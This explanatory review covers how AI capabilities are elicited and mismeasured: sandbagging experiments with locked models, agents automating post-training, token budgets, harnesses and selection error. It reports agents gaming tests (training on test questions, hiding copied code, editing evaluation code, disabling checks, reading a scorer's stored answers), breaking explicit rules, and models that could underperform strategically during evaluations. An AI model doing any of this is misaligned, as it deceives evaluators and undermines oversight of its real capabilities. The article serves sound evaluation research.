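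Much of the blue team's difficulty came from prompting. The team tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses, and found that even irrelevant ones could raise a harmless model's score. Cedar improved less than some of the harmless models did. Its transcripts didn't look suspicious either, because the red team had trained it to match the probabilities that a real weaker model gave to every possible next word, so it made that model's kind of mistakes instead of obviously pretending.

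Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, did better. They detected signs of deception in Cedar on many tasks, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

Fine-tuning on one correct transcript from a stronger model recovered all the hidden performance. It revealed Cedar's hidden capabilities, but the blue team ran out of time before trying it on the hacking tasks where Oak was underperforming. When the researchers fine-tuned Oak this way after the game, its score rose by about 35 points.

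The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so most of the improvement from fine-tuning went beyond what the red team had hidden. Harmless models sometimes improved too. For example, Baobab gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Some of these gains may have been luck, since the blue team kept whichever stage of training scored best on the evaluation itself. Testers therefore can't tell from a jump in score after fine-tuning whether a model was sandbagging or they had elicited its capabilities badly.

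Less direct training was also less reliable. Fine-tuning Cedar on one task usually unlocked others, but fine-tuning Oak, which held back on only one kind of task, produced almost no transfer. In *The Elicitation Game*, training models to stop refusing requests had unlocked hidden capabilities, but here it unlocked none and lowered most scores.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers train models on examples of the evaluation task. This is practical when someone can write or generate a correct answer, but harder for open-ended research, where there may be no reference answer to train on. Training on another model's transcripts may also disrupt how a reasoning model has learned to think.

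### Models with their own reasons to underperform

Locked models are a fairly close match for models that a developer has secretly trained to fail. They may be a poor match for a model that fails deliberately to avoid restrictions or keep its goals. A locked model follows a simple rule learned in training, whereas a strategic model would have to recognise the test, decide which skills to hide and work out how to fail convincingly.

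In some ways that could make it easier to catch. If a model has to reason in writing about when to hold back, testers may be able to read its plan. The red team's direct training removed the need for this reasoning. In an earlier trial game, some models learned to underperform by copying the outputs of a model that had been instructed to underperform. One of them sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes.

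A strategic model, however, could adapt to the elicitation itself. It might perform well during training to avoid changes to its weights, then hold back again on tasks where it thinks nobody can check the answers. Under reinforcement learning, it could avoid ever producing the good answers that training would reward. None of the locked models in these experiments was trying to resist elicitation. Greenblatt and colleagues also note that they trained their locked models specifically to perform the hidden skill well, which may have made it easier to elicit than a naturally hidden one.

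Models already have some of the abilities needed for strategic sandbagging. Studies that Taylor and colleagues cite found that leading models can recognise evaluations, behave differently during them and adjust their performance to resemble a weaker system. In contrived scenarios, some have also schemed to achieve a goal. This shows that models could sandbag on purpose, but not that any has done so to hide a dangerous skill in a real evaluation. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues thought that basic monitoring would probably still catch sandbagging by the models of the time.

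The success of fine-tuning on locked models is therefore good evidence that it can undo simple, trained-in underperformance. Using fine-tuning to support an upper bound on a model's capability also requires assuming that the model isn't resisting the training.

### Agents that do the fine-tuning

People designed the training in all of these experiments. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could design it instead. Each agent received a base model, which predicts text but has not yet learned to follow instructions, and had to raise the model's score on one benchmark. The agent had internet access and ten hours on a single GPU, but no starter code or training data. *PostTrainBench* pairs four base models, all with about 4 billion parameters or fewer, with seven benchmarks.

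In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The base model solved none of the first 20. Claude assembled about 203,000 training examples, but the training ran out of time after almost six hours. Claude then cut the set to 20,000 examples, which brought Gemma's score to 28.7%, and trained again on 30,000, which brought it to 37.3%. Using Claude cost $4.62, and ten hours of GPU time costs up to about $30.

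The best agent in the March 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, averaged 23.2%, while the developers' instruction-tuned versions of the same base models averaged 51.1%. The table compares both to the base models, with and without worked examples in the prompt, and includes a more recent system, TrainExplorer. The overall average gives more weight to tests on which the developers' training had improved scores less.

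| Test | Base model | Base model with examples in prompt | Opus 4.6, March | TrainExplorer, November | Developers' models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 11.4% | 29.2% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 78.5% | 87.0% |
| Science (GPQA) | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 31.8% | 36.2% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 59.0% | 71.5% |
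| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 92.0% | 85.0% |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 34.7% | 70.2% |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 30.9% | 43.3% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 39.0% | 51.1% |

Putting examples in the prompt, without any training, raised the average to 18.1%. Opus 4.6 beat that by 5.1 points, entirely because of function calling, which added about 5.5 points under the benchmark's weights. The other six tests together reduced the lead by about half a point.

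Much of the early improvement was therefore probably elicitation in the narrowest sense. The base models scored 8.5% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from random guessing on its multiple-choice questions, because they often failed to answer in the required format. Rank and colleagues expected that agents could reach around 30% overall just by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers.

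### An uneven comparison

Function calling means turning a request into a correctly written command for another program. On a test of this skill, an agent running GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89%, while Google's own version scored 67%. An agent also trained SmolLM3-3B to score 91%, compared with 84% for its developer's version. Rank and colleagues also count a win on GPQA, by 33% to 31%, but with 448 questions the standard error on each score is about 2 points, so the difference could easily be luck.

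The developers had far more resources than the agents. Their expert teams can spend thousands of GPU hours on this stage of training and try many approaches over a much longer period. But the agents had an easier job, because they trained a separate model for each test, whereas a developer has to produce one model that can chat, reason, write code, handle several languages and behave safely. Google could presumably have beaten 89% if it had cared only about function calling. The agents could also run an evaluation script as they worked, and some used it to find which questions their models were getting wrong.

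Another reason to be somewhat suspicious of the 89% is that the public function-calling dataset labels its test questions as training data, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on them. This happened with three of the four base models. A language model judge checks each run for cheating, and flagged runs receive the base model's score. The 89% run presumably passed this check, but the judge can miss violations.

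### How the agents broke the rules

The rules banned training on test questions, altering the evaluation and submitting a different model. In early trials with simpler instructions, one agent edited the evaluation code to inflate its score, and another downloaded a finished model instead of training the base model. Rank and colleagues rewrote the instructions and added the judge.

Agents kept breaking the rules after that. When Rank and colleagues extended the evaluation to more agents, the judge flagged 23 cases of contaminated training data across five of them. Some agents loaded the test set. MiniMax M2.5 repeated the GPQA questions ten times in its training data and wrote in a code comment that the aim was to "overfit". Others copied test questions into files of supposedly synthetic examples. In one case, Opus 4.6 added a suffix to the names of copied functions, which made the copying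 harder to spot.

Other cases were less clear. Opus 4.6 studied which function-calling questions its model had failed and generated similar ones to train on. It also used a public dataset that contained problems derived from HumanEval. A person tuning a model by hand could do either without considering it cheating, but both make the final score a less reliable measure of performance on new tasks.

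After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model and wrote in a code comment that it had done so. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's service to generate training data. About four and a half hours later, after repeated failures, it used the service anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of its context window by then.

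Opus 4.6 had both the highest average score and the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues see a link between capability and rule-breaking, but Gemini 3.1 Pro is a strong counterexample in their own results. It had the second-highest average score, 21.6%, and no flags.

### Scores by November 2026

Agents have narrowed the gap to the developers' models since March. The version of *PostTrainBench* published at the machine learning conference ICML reports 27.9% for the best agent. By November, the best general-purpose agent in the *TrainExplorer* (2026) comparison was Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, with 36.2%. Claude Code scored 32.9% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 32.0% with Kimi K3. The comparison does not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

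TrainExplorer averaged 39.0% using GLM-5.2, an open model that scored 31.7% in Claude Code and 32.9% in a version of Meta-Harness adapted to this task. Most agents choose supervised fine-tuning at the start and then only adjust the data and settings. TrainExplorer first selects possible strategies from a library of more than 300 research papers, then changes one part of the training process at a time to isolate the cause of each gain or loss. It switched strategy in 37.5% of cases, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code.

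Models can also learn to do this work through fine-tuning. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, on 324 recorded sessions in which stronger models had successfully improved other models. The model's score on PostTrainBench rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, compared with 27.8% for GPT-5.5 in the same set-up. That set-up gave agents pre-downloaded datasets and extra guidance, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from TrainExplorer.

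The 324 sessions that Gao and colleagues used could have taught the model a lot, rather than only bringing out a skill it already had, even though the number of examples was small. Each session could last up to five hours and contained a stronger model's decisions about data, training and debugging.

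## Why measured capability can be too low

Even without sandbagging, a test score understates a model's capability whenever the testers leave out something that would have helped. They may allow too few tokens, choose a harness that doesn't suit the model, or count refusals and badly formatted answers as inability. They may also try too few variants, search only near their starting point, or use a metric that misses partial progress.

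### Too small a budget

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues reported tests of models with budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual defaults. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, in one simple ReAct harness, and added existing results from two hacking tests, for a total of 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. When a conversation grew long, a summary replaced its older messages. Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts on the five main benchmarks, they told the model whether each answer was right (or, on the medical benchmark, how many points it had earned). In the other half, they told the model only that its answer had been saved.

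| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain | Where the curves flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | Mostly between the two budgets |
| FrontierMath (expert-level maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Early for the two oldest models, while later ones generally kept improving |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | All six models were still improving |
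| SWE-bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Varied, with no clear pattern |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | Within the usual budget for every model |

The gains on the two programming benchmarks look small partly because the comparison starts from the most generous published settings. On Terminal-Bench, raising the token budget by only about a third added 1.3 points. An evaluator using the lower end of the published range, about 930,000 tokens, would miss more of the model's capability.

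All ten models tested on a set of 71 short hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the two that had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had apparently reached the limit of its ability, and Mythos Preview was already completing most of the attack.

Feedback made the extra tokens more useful on Humanity's Last Exam, where the larger budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. On FrontierMath, feedback made almost no difference to the gain (11.9 points against 11.4), but those results cover only 12 problems, so each problem is worth more than 8 points. The study counts an attempt as correct if any of its submissions was right, even if the model later changed its answer. Without feedback, a user would need some other way to tell which answer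 to keep.

A fixed token budget tends to hide more of a newer model's ability than an older one's. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and solved them more consistently on five, but savings in tokens were less consistent. Newer models can therefore keep solving more tasks with extra tokens after older ones have stopped improving. On FrontierMath, a budget large enough to capture nearly everything Claude Opus 4 could do would cut off most of the later models while they were still improving. On the short hacking challenges, the improvement from each tenfold increase in tokens rose almost steadily with release date.

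HealthBench showed no such trend, and newer models often start solving tasks at smaller token budgets than older ones. But an evaluator who has used the same modest budget for two years may be underestimating progress on long tasks, and the error may be growing.

Even models of a similar age respond differently to changes in the reasoning setting. *Claw-Eval* (2026) varied this setting on 161 agent tasks and counted a task as passed only if the model succeeded in all three attempts. Moving from low to high raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate from 32.3% to 55.9% but GPT-5.4's only from 57.8% to 60.2%, which narrowed the gap between them from 25.5 points to 4.3.

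### How two models swap places

With a larger increase in budget, the order can reverse. Suppose the testers cut off every answer at a token limit and count unfinished answers as wrong. Then

score = share of answers finished × accuracy of the finished answers

Model A writes short answers, finishes all of them within 500 tokens, and scores 70%. Model B reasons at length and gets 90% of its finished answers right, but finishes only 40% within 500 tokens, so it scores 36%. At 2,000 tokens, B finishes 95% and scores about 86%, while A still scores 70%.

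Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, observed such a reversal with real models. These are their scores on MATH-500, a set of competition problems:

| Token limit | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 49.4% | 30.0% |
| 1,024 | 63.3% | 48.2% |
| 4,096 | 67.1% | 70.8% |

An evaluator who tested only up to 1,024 tokens would have found Llama 15 points ahead. GPT-OSS's final lead could be due to chance, but the same two models switched places more clearly on the easier GSM8K problems. Llama led 62.4% to 48.6% at 256 tokens, but at 1,024 tokens GPT-OSS scored 92.3% and none of the other three models in the study exceeded 80.2%.

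Even 4,096 tokens was too few for a third model, Qwen-3 32B. On the MATH-500 problems that all four models finished, which were probably the easier ones, Qwen scored highest, at 86.7%. GPT-OSS led the full ranking because it finished more of its answers.

These token limits are small, and the models are fairly small. Agent evaluations allow millions of tokens, but the ranking of two models can change at any limit if one model's score has levelled off and the other's hasn't. Tight limits can also lower the scores of larger models more. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), reasoning before answering under a 512-token limit lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's score by 36.2 points and a 27-billion-parameter model's by 77.1.

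Automated elicitation is more exposed to this problem because a search repeats each attempt for every candidate harness. A search like HarnessFlow's makes about 8,000 attempts per benchmark, which would use 80 billion tokens at 10 million tokens per attempt, so whoever pays for the search has a strong reason to keep attempts short. They can give the winning harness a larger token budget afterwards, but the harness that wins with short attempts may not be the best one for long attempts.

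### An ill-fitting harness

Starace published the hypotheses and methods of the GAIA study before collecting any data, which makes it harder to pick flattering results later. Five models attempted 53 easier and 86 harder questions three times each. Besides ReAct, the study used a harness in which three copies of the model plan, act and rate the result, and another in which the model writes a full plan before it starts. The table shows accuracy on the harder questions, excluding runs that crashed because of a particular software fault.

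| Model | ReAct | Plan, act and rate | Plan first | Largest gap | Gap between the two planning harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 points | 3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 points | 1 point |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 points | 11 points |
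| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 points | 4 points |

On the easier questions, the stronger Claude models depended less on the harness, as predicted, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap, contrary to the prediction.

Opus's 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault. During the study, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its own software library couldn't read. The fault affected 314 runs, all of them Claude models in the two planning harnesses. Counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points, but excluding them may overstate it, because the error tended to occur after the software had trimmed old messages from a long run, and long runs probably involve harder questions. The real gap is likely to be between the two figures.

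Because ReAct also had different tools, Starace considers the comparison between the two planning harnesses more reliable, and Opus's gap almost disappears in that comparison. Haiku, the weakest model, was the most sensitive to the choice of harness on both sets of questions, which is closer to the original prediction. Starace had also meant to leave built-in reasoning on but switched it off to control costs, which may have helped the planning harnesses. The study therefore gives good evidence that testing with a single harness can badly underestimate a model's capability, but much weaker evidence that stronger models are more sensitive to the harness.

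*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested more combinations, running ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks, such as cleaning sales data. Six of the seven harnesses came first for at least one model. For example, Claude Code was best for GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenClaw for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Codex for both DeepSeek models.

Many of those wins were narrow, however, and each combination ran only once. The best harness does depend on the model, but choosing one for each model may help little. The researchers chose a harness for each model using some of the tasks, then tested that choice on the rest. Compared with using one harness for every model, this changed average scores by at most 0.14 points, although it raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points.

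A poor match between a model and its harness can greatly lower the model's score. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, whereas each of the other nine models varied by no more than 9.5 points across all seven harnesses. In the runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen often called file-reading tools that Goose doesn't have, while other models read the files through the command line.

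A mismatch between model and harness can also reverse the order of the strongest models. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. Claude solved 36 and Astra 31 in a harness called OpenHands, but Claude solved 19 and Astra 38 in another, PI. Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could be chance, but the gap between the models shifted by 38 percentage points across the two harnesses, which is too much to be chance. Part of the reason may be that PI sets no time limit on commands by default, so one command that hangs can stall a whole run, and Astra usually set its own limits. The developer's own harness isn't always the best choice either, since Astra never got its best score in Codex.

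*When Agents Fail* (2026) also found reversals, and *SciWorkBench* (2026) found that switching between Codex and Claude Code helped some models and hurt others on scientific work. However, *Beyond Final Scores* compared three models in three harness settings on 36 AI research tasks, and their ranking never changed. On programming tasks, *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that elaborate harnesses generally help stronger models less. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, OpenCode scored 34.3 and a minimal harness scored 33.7. METR similarly found that Claude Code and a simple loop performed nearly equally well. Harness effects seem small when the model can work with the tools it has, and large when something specific breaks.

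Manual elicitation is more likely to use a harness that fits the model poorly, because people often reuse one harness for many models. An automated search can adapt the harness to each model if someone reruns the search for each one. The maintainers of *CORE-Bench Hard* learned that their harness fit Claude Opus 4.5 poorly when Nicholas Carlini, an outsider, ran the model in a harness that used Claude Code. The score rose so much, especially after they corrected a few grading errors, that they declared the benchmark solved.

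### Refusals and formatting errors

Refusals affect scores more in some subjects than in others. *HealMed* (2026) counted explicit refusals by four models answering medical questions in nine languages, and the highest overall rate was 0.44%. In the AI Security Institute's review of hacking attempts, one model refused about 30% of the time. Refusals are therefore most likely to distort scores in evaluations of dangerous capabilities, where an underestimate matters most. A company's filters can also distort scores by blocking the model's output. In the GAIA study, a content filter ended 28 runs, all on the same two questions.

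Formatting errors can be just as damaging for agents, because they may prevent the work from happening at all. OpenHands stops a run when the model repeats the same failing action. In the tests by Li and colleagues, this rule ended 55 runs, including 48 in which Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. On one task about a payments system, the harness stopped Kimi after it had designed its solution but before it had written any code. The same design passed in two other harnesses, so METR would call this a spurious failure.

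Scoring programs can also reject correct answers because of their formatting. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) proposes labelling each question from 0 to 3 by how sensitive its scorer is to formatting. If a model's failures cluster among the questions with the most sensitive scorers, the scoring may be the cause.

Formatting faults are mainly a problem for manual elicitation. Someone who reads a few failed runs can easily miss a rare fault, but an automated search selects for fixing it because that raises the score. Every search that Qian and colleagues ran for their main target model fixed a formatting fault. Refusals are harder for automated methods to handle. A search that uses only scores can't distinguish a refusal from a failed attempt, and a builder model may decline to write a prompt that gets around a refusal.

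### Too few variants, or too many alike

Suppose that one in every 20 reasonable changes to a harness would fix a serious problem, and that testers pick changes independently. The chance of finding at least one fix in n tries is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If one in 20 harnesses would elicit a capability, the chance of finding at least one of them is about 23% with five tries and about 95% with 60, roughly the number of harnesses in a typical Meta-Harness run. Manual elicitation is more likely to underestimate capability because people rarely have time for 60 tries. Starace recommends running at least one alternative harness, which can show that a score depends heavily on the harness even if it doesn't reveal the best score available.

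The calculation assumes that tries are independent, but in automated searches they often aren't. If each new prompt is a revision of the last, 60 candidates may contain only a handful of distinct ideas. Automated elicitation is therefore more likely to get stuck near its starting point, especially if it always revises the best prompt so far. GEPA instead keeps a range of prompts to revise. People also get stuck, but they can ask a colleague or start again from a different design.

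Models can also keep repeating themselves within a single attempt. McFadyen and colleagues told models when an answer was wrong and invited them to try a substantially different approach. Even so, about 92% of the unsolved attempts on Humanity's Last Exam, and 99% of those on SWE-bench Pro, ended because the model kept submitting equivalent answers, while few ended because it ran out of tokens.

Models can score higher when they start over instead of continuing one long attempt. When the researchers split the same total budget among ten separate attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded was 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 41.7% for one long attempt. The improvement was less than 3 percentage points on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro. Newer models generally benefited less, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. A tester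 who uses only one of these methods could therefore underestimate some models.

### A metric that misses partial progress

Many benchmarks give a task either full marks or nothing. *Harness-Bench* divides each task into three to seven parts and gives credit for each one, unless the agent breaks a safety rule. On its general tasks, 50.8% of runs earned at least 0.8 out of 1, but only 26.2% earned full marks. In one task, 70 model and harness combinations reviewed expense claims, and 64 got the main rulings right, but 21 of those left out a clause they should have cited. An all-or-nothing score would give those 21 the same mark as runs that produced nothing.

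Scoring only complete success is sometimes the right choice, since a half-finished repair may be useless to a customer, but it is a poor way to see how close a model is to a dangerous capability. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and one model succeeds at each step 50% of the time while another succeeds 70% of the time. If the steps are independent, the first model completes the whole attack with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, and the second with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. If each model made 20 attempts, both would more likely than not score zero. Counting completed steps, as the AI Security Institute does for the 32 steps of The Last Ones, would show the difference between them.

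Automated elicitation is more prone to this last problem because it uses the score to select which changes to keep. If a change to the harness raises the success rate per step from 50% to 70% but the score stays at zero, a search based only on the score can't distinguish the new version from the old one. A person reading the logs would notice that the agent was getting further.

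## Why measured capability can be too high

Testers who try many prompts and report the best score will usually report one that is too high, because the best prompt probably won partly by luck. A score can also be too high because a person or a stronger model did part of the work, or because the model being tested had already seen the answers or cheated.

### The luck of the winner

Suppose testers try 20 prompts, each with a true accuracy of 60%, and score each one on its own random set of 100 questions. If p is the true accuracy and n the number of questions, a single score varies around 60% with a standard deviation of

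√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 percentage points. The scores roughly follow a bell curve, and the highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the middle. The best prompt should therefore score about 1.87 × 4.9 ≈ 9 points too high, at 69%, although it is no better than the other 19. With 1,000 questions each, the standard deviation falls to 1.5 points and the error to about 3.

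| Prompts tried | Average height of the best, in standard deviations | Error with 100 questions | Error with 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.7 points | 1.8 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.1 points | 2.9 points |
| 60 | 2.32 | 11.4 points | 3.6 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 15.9 points | 5.0 points |

Testers normally use the same questions for every prompt, which reduces the error from picking the highest-scoring prompt. Luck that all the prompts share, such as an easy set of questions, raises or lowers every score together, so it doesn't change which prompt scores highest. If r is the correlation between any two prompts' scores, the luck specific to each prompt makes up only a fraction 1 − r of the variance, and the error is multiplied by √(1 − r). For 20 prompts and 100 questions, the error is about 6.5 points when r is 0.5 and 2.9 points when r is 0.9. It disappears if the model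 answers the same questions correctly with every prompt.

A held-out test set removes the upward bias whatever the correlation, because the winner's luck doesn't carry over to new questions and its expected score on them is its true 60%. The test score still has a standard error of 4.9 points on 100 questions, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. This works only if the testers use the test set once. If they change something after seeing the result and test again, they are selecting on the test set too.

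The prompt that scores highest on a set of questions tends to have a score that is too high, because part of its lead is often luck. Statisticians call this error the winner's curse, and *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) is about correcting for it in benchmarks that people tune against. Some of the lead is usually real, because prompts differ in quality. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimised prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the validation questions and 5.2 on the test questions, so about a third of the gain did not carry over. Luck may not explain all of that loss, because the optimiser also used errors on the validation questions to revise the prompts and could have fitted them to those questions.

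The main danger is choosing prompts on a small development set. The two prompts compared in *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) both scored 16 out of 24 on the development examples, but their scores on 120 held-out examples differed by more than 8 points. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) also used 24 tasks to choose its prompt. That prompt still scored higher than the original on 500 tasks about unrelated topics (0.781 against 0.702), but the gain was smaller than on the 24 tasks, which the paper attributes to a small sample and a noisy judge. By contrast, *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) tuned prompts on 150 hospital discharge notes and found little difference in performance on 150 others.

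Even a proper test set can overstate capability if its tasks come from the same source as the development tasks. A prompt full of narrow instructions may do well on both sets but, as *TextReg* (2026) warns, do worse on harder or slightly different tasks.

### Software searches and unrecorded retries

Automated search makes selection error worse because it tries many candidates and because the cost of each attempt encourages people to use few development tasks. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) compared candidates' scores during a search with their scores on held-out questions. The median rank correlation was only 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. The chosen prompt still typically beat the average candidate on the held-out questions, but only by 1.7 points.

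A program that searches for prompts can log every candidate, so anyone reading the log can count them. A person who tries five prompts and records only the best introduces an error of up to 5.7 points on 100 questions, and nobody else can correct for it. Scores also tend to be too high when testers look for faults in the harness only after a low score, then fix what they find and rerun the test, even if the faults are real.

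Retrying individual tasks has a larger effect. If a model succeeds on 60% of attempts at every task, and testers rerun each failure once, its score rises from 60% to 84% (60% + 40% × 60%). METR's 2024 guidelines warn evaluators not to use exclusions and reruns to lower the total score, but this doesn't prevent reruns from raising it.

### Whose capability is it?

Suppose the task is to decipher coded messages. A builder model writes a program that tries every key and detects which one produces English, so the target model only has to copy each message into the program. The target's score rises from 20% to 95%. The messages have been deciphered, but it isn't clear that the target model has become any better at deciphering them.

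One can argue for crediting the whole system, because someone who wants to read the messages can use the program and the model together and won't care which did the hard part. There is also no clear line between this program and the calculators, search engines and code libraries that evaluators already let models use. If the target had written the same program itself during the test, evaluators would count it as the target's own work.

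The argument for crediting only the target is that a high score may depend little on which model is in the harness. If the target scores 95% and a much weaker model scores 93% in the same harness, the 95% is almost no evidence of the target's capability. Using such scores to compare models, or to track progress from one model to the next, would mostly measure the harness's builder. In the strong-to-weak experiments by Qian and colleagues, for instance, some of the reasoning moved into fixed code, and Ding and colleagues found a harness that never called its target.

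These arguments apply to different questions. The system's score measures what someone could do with the builder, the harness and the target together, which is the right measure for misuse if the attacker could plausibly get all three. But a company deciding whether to release the target needs to know what the target adds. If the builder is already public and the harness works nearly as well with an older model, releasing the target adds little on this task, even if the system scores high.

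Replacing the target with a weaker model is a useful test, but if the system still succeeds, that shows only that it didn't need the target's ability. The target might still be able to crack the code alone, and testers would have to remove the program to find out.

### Human help during a run

People can also do the hard step for the model, often without meaning to. METR distinguishes general information from hints. Evaluators may tell a model the current date or how its tools work, because the same text could go in the prompt for every task. A fact that helps with only one task is a hint, and if the model fails without it, METR counts that as a real failure. On a set of hacking tasks, for example, evaluators could tell an agent to check for common security faults, but telling it that a particular server's fault is in the login page would give away part of the solution.

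Repairing errors partway through a run can have a surprisingly large effect. In the earlier example of a ten-step attack, a model with a 70% chance of success at each step had about a 2.8% chance of finishing. If a person repairs the first step that fails and lets the model carry on, the probability becomes

0.7¹⁰ + 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ ≈ 15%

because the model can now afford one mistake. A single correction makes success more than five times as likely. If the person was only restarting a crashed tool, the repaired figure may be the fairer one, but if they corrected the model's plan, the 15% belongs to a team.

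Choosing which transcripts to show can mislead people even when nobody helps the model. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. A developer could publish one success as a demonstration, which would be good evidence that the model can sometimes do the task but no evidence of how often it succeeds.

Telling a model whether each answer is right, as in the feedback condition of McFadyen and colleagues' study, also gives it information. How much this helps depends on how many answers are possible. With four options and unlimited tries, a model that knows nothing will eventually get full marks. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, guessing doesn't work. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that all 14 models it checked had tried to guess a flag at least once, and none had succeeded.

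### Answers the model has already seen

If a test task or its solution appeared in a model's training data, the model can score well through memorisation. METR advises evaluators to use tasks without public solutions, and to require specific evidence of memorisation before excluding a high-scoring task. If they do exclude one, they recalculate the weights of the remaining tasks.

Another way to look for memorisation is to compare a model's results on public and private tasks. METR (2026) made this comparison in a March note on how modelling choices affect its time horizons. About 15% of its tasks are public. Leaving them out made little difference for most models, but it cut Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 50% reliability by 40%. The model had done very well on RE-Bench, a public set of AI research engineering tasks, and METR thought those successes looked legitimate. A large drop may therefore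 mean that a model is good at the kind of task that happens to be public, not that it memorised the answers.

Agents can also find answers during the test. CAISI calls this solution contamination, and it can affect even a benchmark that is newer than the model's training data. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, November 2025) describes a search of CAISI's old evaluation logs in which AI models flagged suspicious runs and people checked them. GPT-5 had solved Cybench challenges in three runs by finding the flag or a walkthrough online, and o3 had done so in one. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice read a newer version of the public software it was repairing, in which the bug was already fixed.

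These cases made up 0.3% of the Cybench logs and 0.1% of the SWE-bench logs, too few to change the scores much. But both figures are lower bounds, and only the newer agents looked up Cybench answers successfully. CAISI also found that it had given models internet access on SWE-bench Verified while other evaluators had not. It now runs coding tests offline. For hacking tests, it allows software installation and access to a list of approved sites, since blocking all internet access could make the score too low by preventing research a real attacker would do.

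### Cheating on the scorer

An agent can also get a high score by exploiting the scoring program. In an example from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, returned that answer, and disabled the step that made the timer accurate. The program therefore appeared correct and almost infinitely fast.

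METR found that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, its main set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of at least 30%, and on one RE-Bench task o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests the rate may have been higher because the model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though RE-Bench's tasks were also harder and used a different harness.

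CAISI found less cheating of this kind on SWE-bench Verified, where 0.2% of the logs contained a successful case. All five cases came from o4-mini, which in one case disabled a failing check instead of fixing the bug. The rate was 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, in which models must attack a server through a particular known vulnerability. Several models instead overwhelmed the server with traffic, and the scorer counted the crash as a success. At least three of the 15 tasks had loopholes that more than one model found. Each task is worth almost 7 points, so a model that exploited all three could gain up to 20.

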